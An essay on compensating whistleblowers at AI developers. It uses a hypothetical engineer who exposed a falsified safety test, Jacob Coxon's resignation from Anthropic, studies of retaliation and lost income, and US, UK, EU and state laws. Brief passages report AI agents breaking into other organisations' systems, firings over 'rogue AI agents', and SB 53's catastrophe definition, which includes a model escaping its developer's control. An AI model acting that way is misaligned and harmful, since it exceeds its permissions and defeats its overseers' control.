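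Measuring her loss properly removes part of the problem. Suppose $40,000 of her $300,000 pay was a yearly bonus for passing tests that she knew were false. She had no right to that money, so she cannot claim it as a loss. Her lost pay over six years then falls from $700,000 to $460,000, and her total loss to $1.02 million. Officials would still have to decide whether her guilt justifies a further cut in compensation, and a small one is probably enough if she acted under orders.

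### Going public first

According to Bigus and Momsen, the European directive lets whistleblowers choose between internal channels and the authorities, but protects disclosures to the media only in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities fail to act. Germany's Federal Labour Court has traditionally expected employees to report internally first, except for serious crimes and crimes committed by the employer.

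The order in which the engineer discloses can affect how much compensation she should get. Suppose a complaint to the board had a 30% chance of getting the test corrected without harming her career. If it failed, she would have gone to a newspaper and lost $1.26 million. Trying the board first would then have saved her $378,000 on average. If she could have foreseen this and went to the newspaper anyway, Thaysen and Albertsen would make her bear that part of the loss. But if waiting for the board would have exposed users to $400,000 of expected harm, more than her expected saving, she was right to go public at once and should keep her full claim.

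A rule that whistleblowers must go to the authorities before the press makes less sense when the danger they report is legal. If no law required the safety test, there may be no authority with the power to act on a whistleblower's report, in which case she has to choose between telling the board that approved the test and telling the public.

### Setting a baseline

A court cannot observe how the claimant's career would have gone without the disclosure, so it has to infer this from her past pay and reviews, and from what happened to similar colleagues who kept quiet. Colleagues are a useful guide because an industry-wide fall in pay would affect them too. But they may have been promoted for keeping quiet, in which case the comparison would overstate what she would have earned honestly.

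Compensation for a lost promotion depends on how the uncertainty is handled. The engineer had a 40% chance of a promotion worth $50,000 a year for five years, or $250,000 in all. One approach pays the full amount if the promotion was more likely than not, and nothing otherwise, so she would get nothing. The other pays for the lost chance, so she would get $100,000. If her chance had been 60%, she would get $250,000 under the first approach and $150,000 under the second. Paying for the chance seems fairer, because under the first approach an employer could deny promotions to many whistleblowers who each had a 40% chance and never pay, even though about two in five of them would have been promoted.

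It is even harder to prove that other firms refused to hire someone because she blew the whistle. The European directive covers industry-wide blacklisting, but few managers would write down that this was why they rejected her. Employers may avoid whistleblowers even when it costs them money. In the Hamburg experiment, when there was no protection, employers dismissed about 30% of the productive employees who reported, though each dismissal cost the employer 10 points. The engineer's best evidence would be a record of her job applications and their results, compared with those of similar engineers laid off in ordinary cuts.

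Claimants are usually expected to look for work, because compensation is meant to cover losses they could not reasonably avoid. If the engineer turns down a suitable job at $220,000 and stays out of work for another year, she loses $300,000 that year, but only $80,000 of it results from her disclosure, and she should bear the rest. She does not have to take the first job she finds, such as one in a shop, if a few more months of searching would probably get her back into engineering. The cost of a reasonable search is part of her loss, even if the search fails.

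A claimant may also refuse work on principle. If she thinks every AI developer is putting the public in danger, she may turn down $300,000 from a rival and take $120,000 at a charity. Her former employer can fairly object to paying the difference, because she could have earned the same $300,000 at the rival. She could reply that what she learned at her old job made such work impossible for her. This reply is good if the rival also falsifies tests, but weak if she simply prefers the charity.

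### Shares that vest later, or triple in value

Unvested shares should count for less than vested ones, because the claimant might have left before they vested. Suppose only $300,000 of the engineer's shares had vested, and another $100,000 would have vested at the end of each of the next two years. If she had a 10% chance each year of losing the job for other reasons, the unvested shares were worth $90,000 plus $81,000, or $171,000. She should also deduct any shares that a new employer gives her for the same period.

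A private company's shares have no market price, so experts can start from what investors paid in the last funding round. But investors often buy shares with better rights than the staff's, such as being paid first if the company is sold. Staff may also be unable to sell without the company's permission. One expert might value the engineer's holding at the investors' price of $500,000, while another might take off 30% because she can't sell and value it at $350,000, and both valuations would be reasonable.

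The date used to value the shares also matters. Suppose the developer cancels all $500,000 of her vested shares, then lists on the stock exchange two years later at three times the price. If it owes her only $500,000, it keeps a $1 million gain on property it wrongly took. The simplest remedy is to return the shares, which avoids the valuation and leaves her with the same risk as her colleagues. If that is impossible, the court should set the valuation date by a general rule, because otherwise she would choose the day with the highest price and the developer would choose the day with the lowest. A public fund could reasonably pay her the $500,000 and leave her to claim the rest from the developer.

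She would have a weaker claim to the gain if the price tripled only because buyers still believed the false test. She would also have gained less if she had sold early, as many people do when most of their savings are in one company.

### Jacob Coxon and warning by resignation

If the engineer resigns because her manager ordered her to sign another false test, the developer owes her about as much as if it had fired her, since her only alternatives were to join the fraud or to refuse and expect dismissal. But if the developer has done nothing wrong and she leaves because she thinks its plans are too dangerous, she has no claim under corrective justice, because nobody has retaliated against her. Under Thaysen and Albertsen's theory, she can then claim what she lost only if resigning achieved something that a warning from inside the company would not have.

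Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is close to this second case. He announced it on X on 8 September 2026, after about three years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic* quotes his claims that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives".

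Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that staff had to stay for six months before their equity vested, and that he left before "any" of his did. But a report by the news agency AFP in The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), says he left before his shares "fully vested", which could mean he kept some. AFP's French report in Boursorama, *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), matches Coxon's account. He still had his equity in OpenAI.

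He did not allege a specific breach. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he was worried about where the pressure to race would lead. In November he said that a chart in Anthropic's presentation to investors was a major reason he left, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026). He took it to mean that gains in training efficiency were accelerating. The published chart runs to October 2026, after he had left, so he had presumably seen earlier figures. Even if he read it correctly, the chart is evidence of danger, not of misconduct. He also said that he would not break his confidentiality agreement, so he may know more than he has disclosed.

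Coxon's belief would probably pass a test of reasonableness. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger's agreement shows that Coxon was not passing on a rumour, though it doesn't prove the prediction. If the rule required proof, nobody could decide his claim until the danger had either arrived or passed.

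The effect of his warning is also hard to determine. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that within days the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed that AI development needed to slow down. They may have been responding to him, but they had other reasons to agree, because AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer.

No published figure shows how much equity Coxon gave up. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Boursorama says that most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires, but his own loss depends on how long he would otherwise have stayed. For example, a $2 million grant might vest evenly over four years, with the first $250,000 due after six months. On those terms, he lost $250,000 in shares if he would otherwise have left at six months, and all $2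 million if he would have stayed for four years. The loss also depends on the date used to value the shares, because the company's value fell about 13% on its first day of trading, to $1.3 trillion.

An opponent of compensation would point out that Coxon could have waited two months, collected his first shares and then given the same warning. Coxon told AFP that there could be highly dangerous AI systems by the end of 2027, so he could reply that two months was a large part of the time left. He could add that leaving early made him more believable because, as he told Mills, he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

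The second reply creates a difficulty for compensation. If a fund had promised to replace Coxon's equity, his departure would have cost him less and been weaker evidence of sincerity. Paying him in Anthropic shares would also have restored the financial interest in the company's valuation that he had just given up. These are reasons to pay cash to people who resign, and perhaps to cover only part of their loss. But they don't justify paying nothing, because then only people who can afford the loss could warn the public in this way. Coxon could afford it better than most. He later promised to give the value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations, but that pledge is separate from his loss.

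There is no sign that Anthropic retaliated against Coxon, so he has no claim against it for retaliation, and he does not need help to avoid poverty. Eyal would support a claim on the public, because Coxon did nothing wrong by leaving. Thaysen and Albertsen would support one only if he could expect his resignation to prevent more harm than it caused him. Even a small chance of making a catastrophe less likely would easily meet that condition, but thousands of other AI workers could also meet it by resigning. A public fund could hardly pay all of them, so it would have to require something more definite than a general warning, such as facts that the public did not already have.

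Researchers OpenAI reportedly dismissed may have had such facts. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company fired them for allegedly sharing information about rogue AI agents. An OpenAI executive told the New York City Council that she did not know whether this was the reason, and that the company has strong policies against retaliation. If the researchers honestly reported a real danger to someone who could act on it, and OpenAI fired them for it, they have a much better claim than Coxon, who is far better known.

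## What whistleblowers lose in practice

The engineer's loss of $1.26 million is based on invented numbers. Researchers' estimates of what real whistleblowers lose range from about $6,500 a year to more than £480,000 in total. Much of the gap comes from how the researchers found the people they studied.

### How often employers retaliate

One of the highest rates, 82%, comes from a study of 216 corporate fraud cases from 1996 to 2004 by the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) report in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that 14 of the 17 employee whistleblowers in that sample were fired, pushed into quitting or given significantly different duties. Even if the 17 had been a random sample of all employee whistleblowers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 94%. They were not, since each had come forward in a fraud case against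 a large company.

Dey and her co-authors studied far more people. They obtained a list of 5,138 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. From court documents, they identified 897 employees who had raised the problem inside the firm before suing, and recorded how each said the firm had treated them.

One study reports that firms fired the whistleblower in 37% of cases and did not retaliate in 20%. But these figures are shares of all the firms' responses that employees mentioned, and many employees mentioned more than one. Dividing the same counts by the number of employees gives higher rates of retaliation.

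| What the employee reported | Mentions | Share of all 1,355 mentions | Share of 897 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | 505 | 37% | 56% |
| Harassment | 219 | 16% | 24% |
| Threats | 135 | 10% | 15% |
| Quitting | 99 | 7% | 11% |
| Demotion | 82 | 6% | 9% |
| Suspension | 34 | 3% | 4% |
| A lawsuit against the employee | 6 | 0.4% | 1% |
| No retaliation | 275 | 20% | 31% |

If nobody is counted twice in the same row, 56% lost their jobs and 69% suffered some kind of retaliation. These figures are much closer to the 82% that Dyck and his co-authors found, especially as their figure also covers changed duties.

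These accounts still come only from people who were suing. A worker whose manager fixes the problem has little reason to go to court, and a worker who has already lost her job has less to lose by suing. Suppose 100 workers report problems to their managers. The firms fix 80 of the problems and fire 4 of the 80 workers who raised them. The other 20 workers sue, and 14 of them have lost their jobs. A researcher who reads only the lawsuits will find a dismissal rate of 70%, when the rate among all 100 workers is 18%.

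The list of lawsuits also leaves out about 2,500 that remained under seal. According to Dey and colleagues, some whistleblowers had persuaded a judge to keep the case secret, typically because they still worked for the firm. These whistleblowers may have escaped retaliation.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) was written to advise governments on a whistleblower programme for AI. It examines 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US support group. At least 17 of the whistleblowers (57%) faced retaliation, and the figure rises to 67% if everyone whose case was unclear is included. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four received death threats.

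The dismissal rate among the famous cases is about half the rate in the lawsuits, but the two samples have little in common. The famous cases include intelligence staff and a few outsiders, such as the campaigner Erin Brockovich, who did not work for the polluting company and so could not lose a job there. Beri and Baker also acknowledge that they selected people whose warnings succeeded. Someone who was fired and whose story no newspaper would print could not appear on either list.

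### Income after a lawsuit

Dey and colleagues ran background checks on 1,168 of the employees who had sued. They could not see anyone's pay, so they used the median income of each whistleblower's neighbourhood as a proxy. It averaged $75,592 in the year before the lawsuit and $75,556 in the year after. The average was slightly higher over the ten years after the lawsuit than over the ten years before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

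But the whistleblowers might have done better without the lawsuit, so the researchers also compared 86 of them with 86 colleagues of similar age and position at the same firms. Relative to these colleagues, the whistleblowers' neighbourhood income fell by 7.3% in the first year and by 8.6% over ten years, or about $6,500 a year. This comparison covers 172 people, not the full 1,168.

Neighbourhood income is a poor guide to a temporary loss. If the engineer spends a year without pay but keeps her house, the data will show no change. If she sells the house to pay her lawyer and then finds an equally good job, the data may show a lasting fall in income that never happened. Debt records suggest that some whistleblowers ran short of money. They were 7.7 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to face a court judgment or a lien (a legal claim on property for an unpaid debt) in the first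 year, and about two points more likely in the longer run. The researchers found no significant difference in bankruptcy or divorce.

The colleagues are also an imperfect comparison. Some may have known about the fraud and kept quiet, and the scandal may have damaged their careers too. If it did, the estimate is too low.

The researchers also found 89 whistleblowers on a professional networking site. They spent an average of 1.1 years between the job at the accused firm and the next one. The next job was better for 31%, equivalent for 21% and worse for 10%, while 21% became self-employed. About eight years after the lawsuit, 58% had a latest job at least as good as the one they had lost.

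This is more encouraging than most stories about whistleblowers, but people who never found decent work have little reason to keep an online profile up to date. Self-employment could mean a thriving consultancy or a last resort. At $75,000 a year, a gap of 1.1 years between jobs costs $82,500 in lost pay. The estimated long-run loss would take more than 12 years to add up to that much.

### An average award that few people receive

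Dey and colleagues conclude that rewards largely make up for these losses. They multiply an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a whistleblower's share of 20%, which gives an expected award of about $140,000. That would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for 21 years.

The money is distributed unevenly, which the average doesn't show. On these figures, 185 of every 1,000 whistleblowers receive $760,000 and the other 815 receive nothing. People who lose their cases may also have lost their jobs. Those who win wait an average of four years for the money, but most of the unpaid bills come in the first year.

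The $140,000 average is also probably too low. The $3.8 million figure already includes a zero for every year in which a court had no settlement, so multiplying it by the chance of a settlement seems to count the failures twice. The 5,138 lawsuits brought in $18.3 billion, or about $3.6 million each, and 20% of that is about $710,000. Several whistleblowers sometimes share one award, so the average per person would be lower, but still well above $140,000. A higher average strengthens the claim that whistleblowers as a group gain more than they lose, but it doesn't help the majority whose lawsuits bring in no money, and compensation matters most for them.

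### The cost of losing a job

The largest estimates come from *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, a study by Kenny and Fotaki funded by Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. They surveyed 92 whistleblowers in 2018 and separately interviewed 58. They found participants, mostly in the United States and Britain, through support groups and personal contacts, and included only people who had left or been moved from their role because of a disclosure. The study therefore cannot show how often whistleblowers lose their jobs, but it is a good source on what happens to those who do.

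Of the sixty people who gave their earnings before and after speaking up, forty now earned less, nine about the same and eleven more. The report gives 67% as both the share whose earnings fell and the average size of the fall, but the second figure may be a mistake. Respondents who had been unemployed at any point had spent an average of three and a half years out of work. Of the 77 who answered a question about blacklisting, only 29% said they had not been blacklisted.

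Their spending rose at the same time. Of the 40 people who estimated their legal costs, 17 had spent less than £10,000, 13 had spent between £10,000 and £100,000, and 10 had spent over £100,000, including two over £1 million. The engineer's $60,000 falls in the middle group. Those who retrained for another career paid about £16,000 on average. Out-of-pocket health care cost roughly £2,000 a year, split almost equally between physical and mental health.

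Kenny and Fotaki add lost income to these expenses and put the average cost at £216,987 (about $285,000) per person. For the 40 people who reported lost earnings, the average cost was £483,654, or £58,114 a year. They account for £19.3 million of the roughly £20 million total for all 92 people. The average for the other 52 is only about £12,000, but 32 of them gave no usable income figures, so some may have lost pay that the total leaves out.

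A compensation scheme that paid everyone the average cost of £217,000 would work badly. More than half of the respondents reported costs below £100,000, so the payment would leave them far better off than before. One in five reported costs above £500,000, and the payment would cover less than half of their loss. This is a strong reason to assess each person's loss separately, even though that takes longer.

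About two thirds of the respondents said their physical health had worsened, and a similar share said the same of their mental health. However, 24% said their mental health had improved, and 71% reported peace of mind as a benefit of the disclosure. Those who had made a good career change were over five times more likely to report better mental health. There was no comparison group, so some of the illness might have happened anyway, and losing a job is also hard on people who never blew the whistle. But stress seems common in other samples too. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. The court and divorce records that Dey and her co-authors searched would not show these changes in health.

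Disclosure also takes time. Of the 61 people who estimated how many hours they had spent on their cases, 24 estimated more than 1,000, or 25 weeks of full-time work. The £216,987 figure does not include the value of that time.

Among people with lost earnings, the yearly cost in this survey is nearly 12 times the $6,500 in the American lawsuits. Some of the difference arises because the survey covers only people who lost their position, counts legal and medical bills, and asks people directly about their pay. The lawsuits include people who stayed in their jobs or quickly found better ones, and many of the losses don't show up in the neighbourhood data. Recruitment also affects the survey's estimates. Kenny and Fotaki suggest that these may be too low, because people in touch with support groups have more help than other whistleblowers. The estimates seem at least as likely to be too high,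 since someone who finds a new job within a month has little reason to contact a support group.

### Does the prospect of money bring people forward?

Dey and colleagues also tested whether larger rewards lead to more reports. Between 1994 and 2007, three US appeals courts made rulings that raised what whistleblowers in their regions could expect to gain. One ruling allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint. The researchers compared the change in the number of lawsuits after each ruling with the trend in regions the rulings did not affect.

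Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits where the incentives had risen. The average court district had fewer than three such lawsuits a year, so this is roughly one extra lawsuit per district every five years. The evidence is fairly weak because the estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Another method gave a larger increase and a clearer result.

The extra lawsuits do not seem to have been frivolous. The government investigated for about 36% longer, and the share of lawsuits that ended in a settlement rose by three percentage points. The share of employees who raised the problem internally first did not fall, contrary to what some economic models of rewards would predict. But the rulings only made existing rewards a little more generous, so they don't show what would happen if a government offered money to workers who could previously expect none.

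Money was a less common motive in the famous cases. Beri and Baker judged from interviews and press reports that at least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons, at least ten had a grudge, and eight had a financial motive. Money may have been the only motive for just one, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers had used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so their cases don't show that money is unimportant. At least 13 of them spoke up despite fearing retaliation, and the group excludes people whom that fear kept silent. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower programme pay a share of the penalty, perhaps a larger one than US financial regulators pay, because AI workers may be giving up lucrative careers.

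Fame may also have improved outcomes for these people. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43% to 57% of them, but it helped 17% to 30%. Brockovich received $2.5 million as part of her fee from the settlement and became a clean water campaigner. A hospital cleaner who reports a chemical leak is unlikely to have that opportunity.

### Going back to work

A whistleblower who gets her old job back loses much less than one who never works in her field again. Tribunals rarely order reinstatement, partly because they know little about when it works. For *Retaliation for Whistleblowing*, Lewis interviewed 11 whistleblowers in 2021, five who had lost their jobs and returned to the same employer and six who had kept their jobs but moved to another post. He reports that six called the outcome successful, three called it unsuccessful and three were unsure, but these figures add up to 12, one more than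 the number he interviewed.

Some of the successes were modest. One academic, who lost about $600,000 and had chronic post-traumatic stress, considered the return to work successful because it brought a short period of pay. A law enforcement officer did much better, returning with full back pay and staying for three years. By then, everyone above the officer in the chain of command had been replaced. New managers also helped a senior public servant, who returned after two years away and received an apology. The public servant retired two and a half years later, having lost any sense of purpose at work.

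In one of the failures, a patient advocate accepted reinstatement, but the job turned out to be a six-month contract without real duties, and three years of unemployment followed. An official who calculated compensation on the day of the reinstatement offer would have counted the advocate as re-employed and stopped the payments. Reassessing the loss after a year or two would be safer.

Lewis warns that people with worse experiences may have been less willing to talk to him, so his interviews don't show how often a return works. They do show that it can, particularly if the managers involved in the retaliation have gone.

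Most whistleblowers who rebuild their careers do so elsewhere, and their prospects may depend heavily on whether the new employer knows what they did. University of Galway's *Case Studies* include Richard Bowen, who blew the whistle twice in American banking. In the 1980s he lost his job after warning about risky energy loans, but he kept the matter quiet and other banks were willing to hire him. In 2006 and 2007 he warned senior executives at Citigroup about defective mortgages. He lost that job in early 2008, later gave evidence on national television and became a professor of accounting. He now tells people that if they speak out, they are "probably blowing up" their career in the industry.

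Cathy Scharf kept her secret for longer. She discovered that a small Utah bank was laundering money for gambling sites and passed evidence to a regulator while still working there. She had moved to a new job before either employer knew, and later became a senior vice president at another bank. People like Scharf may lose little or nothing, and researchers who look for whistleblowers in lawsuits and support groups will often miss them. A confidential channel could therefore protect workers and reduce compensation costs.

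### Applying the figures to AI developers

These studies cover fraud against the US government, public services and famous cases up to 2020, so they are an uncertain guide to what AI workers lose. If the engineer's pay fell by 8.6% for six years, as the American lawsuits suggest, she would lose about $155,000, compared with $700,000 in the original calculation. If she instead spent three and a half years without work, the average among unemployed respondents to the British-funded survey, and then earned $220,000 a year for the remaining two and a half, she would lose $1.25 million. With her shares and legal fees, the total would be about $715,000 in the first case and $1.81 million in the second.

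The shares are the same in both cases because none of the studies measures lost shares separately. This gap is serious because Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon both put equity at risk when they left AI developers, and it may have been worth far more than a year's pay. A measure based on neighbourhood income would not reflect the loss of that equity unless the person moved house.

Beri and Baker give two reasons to expect larger losses in AI. Pay can be very high: in 2025 Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The industry is also small and close-knit, so news of a disclosure travels quickly, and whistleblowers may lose friends as well as jobs. But a rival that needs skilled engineers may care more about a candidate's ability than about a past disclosure. A study that tracked all of a major developer's departing employees for ten years,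 whether or not they had criticised it, would provide better evidence than more well-known cases.

### People who stayed silent

The largest group missing from all this research is workers who saw something wrong and told nobody. They file no lawsuits and join no support groups. Beri and Baker noted what they could about colleagues who had kept quiet, but the information was too sparse and imprecise to publish.

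If the workers who expect to lose the most are the least likely to report wrongdoing, the losses researchers observe will be smaller than those the silent workers avoided. Suppose ten engineers know about a false test. Five would lose $100,000 each by reporting it, the other five would lose $2 million each, and only the first five are willing to speak. A researcher would find an average loss of $100,000, and a government that relied on this figure might set aside $1 million to compensate all ten. But if the other five came forward because they were promised full compensation, the government would owe $10.5 million.

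Workers who stay silent about wrongdoing can suffer too, and researchers know even less about their losses. Some resign to get away from the problem, while others take the blame when it comes out or live with having said nothing. A worker who quits quietly and takes a 10% pay cut has suffered a career loss because of her employer's wrongdoing, but a whistleblower fund would pay her nothing because she made no disclosure. Surveys that ask all staff what they have seen, whether they reported it and what happened next could include workers like her. They would also have to include people who reported a problem to a manager, saw it fixed and kept their jobs, because otherwise nobody can tell how dangerous it is to speak up.

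## What the law pays whistleblowers now

Courts award whistleblowers money for career losses mostly under laws against retaliation. These laws resemble corrective justice, because the worker has to show that her employer wronged her to recover the resulting losses. They offer nothing to someone like Jacob Coxon, whose employer did not punish him. What they offer the engineer depends on whom she told, what kind of danger she reported and where she works.

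### How a retaliation claim works

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. The Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who tell a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress about what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders or one of a few related offences. To win a claim, the engineer would have to show that she made such a report, that the developer knew about it, that the developer harmed her in some way, such as by dismissing or demoting her, and that the report contributed to that decision. The developer could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the report. Otherwise, the court would decide on a remedy.

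Many claims fail because the Act does not cover the worker. Two US senators complained that the Labor Department's narrow readings of the Act had led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Many of the workers in those cases lost because they worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors.

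The employer faces a higher standard of proof than the worker. The worker has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision, and the Supreme Court held in 2024 that she need not prove that the employer meant to punish her. The employer has to show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway. Suppose the developer was already planning job cuts, and a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that it would have dismissed the engineer without her report. She would lose if she had to prove that the report made the difference. Under Sarbanes-Oxley she wins as long as the report contributed, because a 60% chance falls well short of clear and convincing evidence.

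British law makes this harder for a dismissed worker, who wins only if the disclosure was the sole or principal reason for her dismissal. The engineer would lose if the job cuts were the main reason and her report a lesser one. For smaller harms, such as a withheld bonus, a worker wins if the disclosure materially influenced the employer. Under the European Union's whistleblower directive, a worker only has to show that she reported a breach and then suffered harm. Courts must then presume that the employer retaliated, and the employer has to prove that it had proper grounds.

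### A disputed dismissal at OpenAI

A dismissal at OpenAI shows why it is so hard to prove that someone lost their job for raising concerns. Sayidali and colleagues, citing a Wall Street Journal report, write that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026 after she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to anything she had raised and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues' account is second-hand, and they are campaigning for a stronger law.

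The main public evidence for retaliation is the timing of the dismissal, but its weight depends on facts about the company that outsiders rarely know. Suppose 400 employees at a company object to its plans, and within two months it dismisses four of them for unrelated reasons. If it also dismisses 12 in retaliation during that time, any one of the 16 dismissals is 75% likely to be retaliation. If it dismisses only one in retaliation, the figure is 20%.

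A court would want to know when the employee first complained of discrimination, whether the people who decided to dismiss her knew about her objections, and how the company had treated other managers accused of similar conduct. The company holds nearly all of this evidence and may have a good reason not to publish it, since the records concern another employee.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employer might receive a genuine complaint about the manager that would normally lead to a warning, but dismiss her because she had become a nuisance. She would probably win under the Sarbanes-Oxley standard, because her objections contributed to the decision, but she might lose under the British standard for dismissal.

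Under a 2023 California law, SB 497, a court presumes that an employer retaliated if it punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected reports. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt the same rule for AI workers. The rule would help someone who has little evidence apart from the dates. It would not have settled the dispute at OpenAI, because an employer can rebut the presumption by giving a legitimate reason. It might also tempt a worker who expects to be fired to report something first, as some participants did in the Hamburg experiment. That risk seems modest, since the employer could still rebut the presumption.

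### What the older laws pay

A worker who wins can receive very different sums under different laws, even for the same loss.

| Law | Pay lost before judgment | Later lost pay | Other losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Full amount, with interest | Reinstatement, or front pay if that is unworkable | Other damages and legal costs |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Double, with interest | Reinstatement, and possibly front pay | Legal costs |
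| False Claims Act | Double, with interest | Reinstatement, or front pay if that is unworkable | Other damages and legal costs |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Full amount | Reinstatement or expected future losses | Usually no legal costs |
| EU whistleblower directive | Full amount, under national law | Reinstatement or future losses, under national law | Full compensation, under national law |

Sarbanes-Oxley comes closest to compensation in the strict sense, because courts must give the worker whatever relief is necessary to make her whole. But she has only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, so she may lose her claim if she spends those months looking for a job and hoping to avoid a lawsuit.

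The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, gives workers more time to sue and doubles their back pay. But the Supreme Court held in 2018 that it protects only people who reported to the SEC before their employer retaliated. If the engineer had told only her manager or an AI regulator, she could not sue under it. The retaliation provision of the False Claims Act covers workers who try to stop fraud against the government. She could sue under that provision if, for example, the developer had used the false test to sell its model to a federal agency.

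Doubling back pay helps workers who lost a lot of pay before judgment much more than those who lost little. A colleague who loses $500,000 in shares but starts an equally good job the next day has no back pay to double. Delay also increases the award. If the engineer's case took one year, her back pay would be $300,000, and doubling would add another $300,000. If it took six years, both amounts would be $700,000. This gives the developer a reason to settle early, but the engineer has to live without the money in the meantime.

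When courts award front pay, they have to estimate a whistleblower's future losses, which depend on promotions, other job offers and the chance that she would have left anyway. Reinstatement avoids much of this guesswork, but it sends her back to managers who may still resent her. Some of the people Lewis interviewed had returned successfully after such managers left.

British tribunals can award a whistleblower her full financial loss, because Parliament exempted whistleblowers from the upper limit on compensation that has applied to ordinary unfair dismissal. In claims about harm short of dismissal, tribunals can also award compensation for injury to feelings. But each side usually pays its own lawyers, so legal fees reduce what a winning worker keeps. If a worker applies within seven days of her dismissal and her claim seems likely to succeed, the tribunal can order her employer to keep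 paying her until the full hearing.

The European directive leaves the details to each member state but requires full compensation. Its introductory text mentions lost wages, future losses, legal expenses, medical treatment, and pain and suffering. This covers more than the American remedies for back pay, though the amount a worker receives still depends on how her country's courts value each loss. The same text warns that large organisations might routinely pay compensation to avoid taking whistleblowers back. A wealthy AI developer could easily afford to do this, so requiring it to reinstate whistleblowers may deter retaliation better than requiring it to pay them.

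### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects some AI workers directly. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which only the largest models reach, and covers their employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer would probably qualify because she worked on safety tests, but an accountant who found a memo about those tests would not, nor would an outside contractor.

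A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who has authority over her or the power to investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in a particular way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

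This threshold excludes many serious dangers. The $50 million accident that the engineer feared would cause only a twentieth of the required damage, so her report would not count unless the accident might also kill or injure more than 50 people. She might still qualify by reporting a breach of the Act, which forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. Her case would be strong if the developer had publicly relied on the false test to show that it followed its framework. SB 53 would be less useful to the executive whom OpenAI dismissed, because concerns about child safety in a consumer product do not normally fit its definition of catastrophe.

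SB 53 offers limited remedies. A court may order the developer to pay an employee's legal fees if she wins, and she can ask for a temporary order, such as one that stops the company from dismissing her while the case continues. The burden of proof also favours her, since the developer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated her the same way had she not reported. But the law does not mention back pay, lost shares or any other damages. To recover those, the engineer would probably rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct, or on a separate claim that the developer dismissed her in violation of public policy.

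Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The limit to safety staff is hard to defend because it mainly excludes people who come across good evidence by accident. A company may reasonably want confidential warnings to come from people who understand them, but a requirement of reasonable cause already excludes employees who are guessing. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad. Legislators who copy SB 53 could therefore copy this limit too.

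SB 53 also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and to keep the people who use it informed. The channel may help the engineer more than the right to sue. If she could report the false test without giving her name and the company corrected it, she might keep her job, her shares and her $60,000.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes safety duties on developers of the most powerful models but has no anti-retaliation remedy of its own. Workers in New York depend on the state's general whistleblower law, which is in some ways better than SB 53. It protects any employee who reasonably believes that her employer's practice is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if she does not work on safety and the danger does not threaten 50 people.

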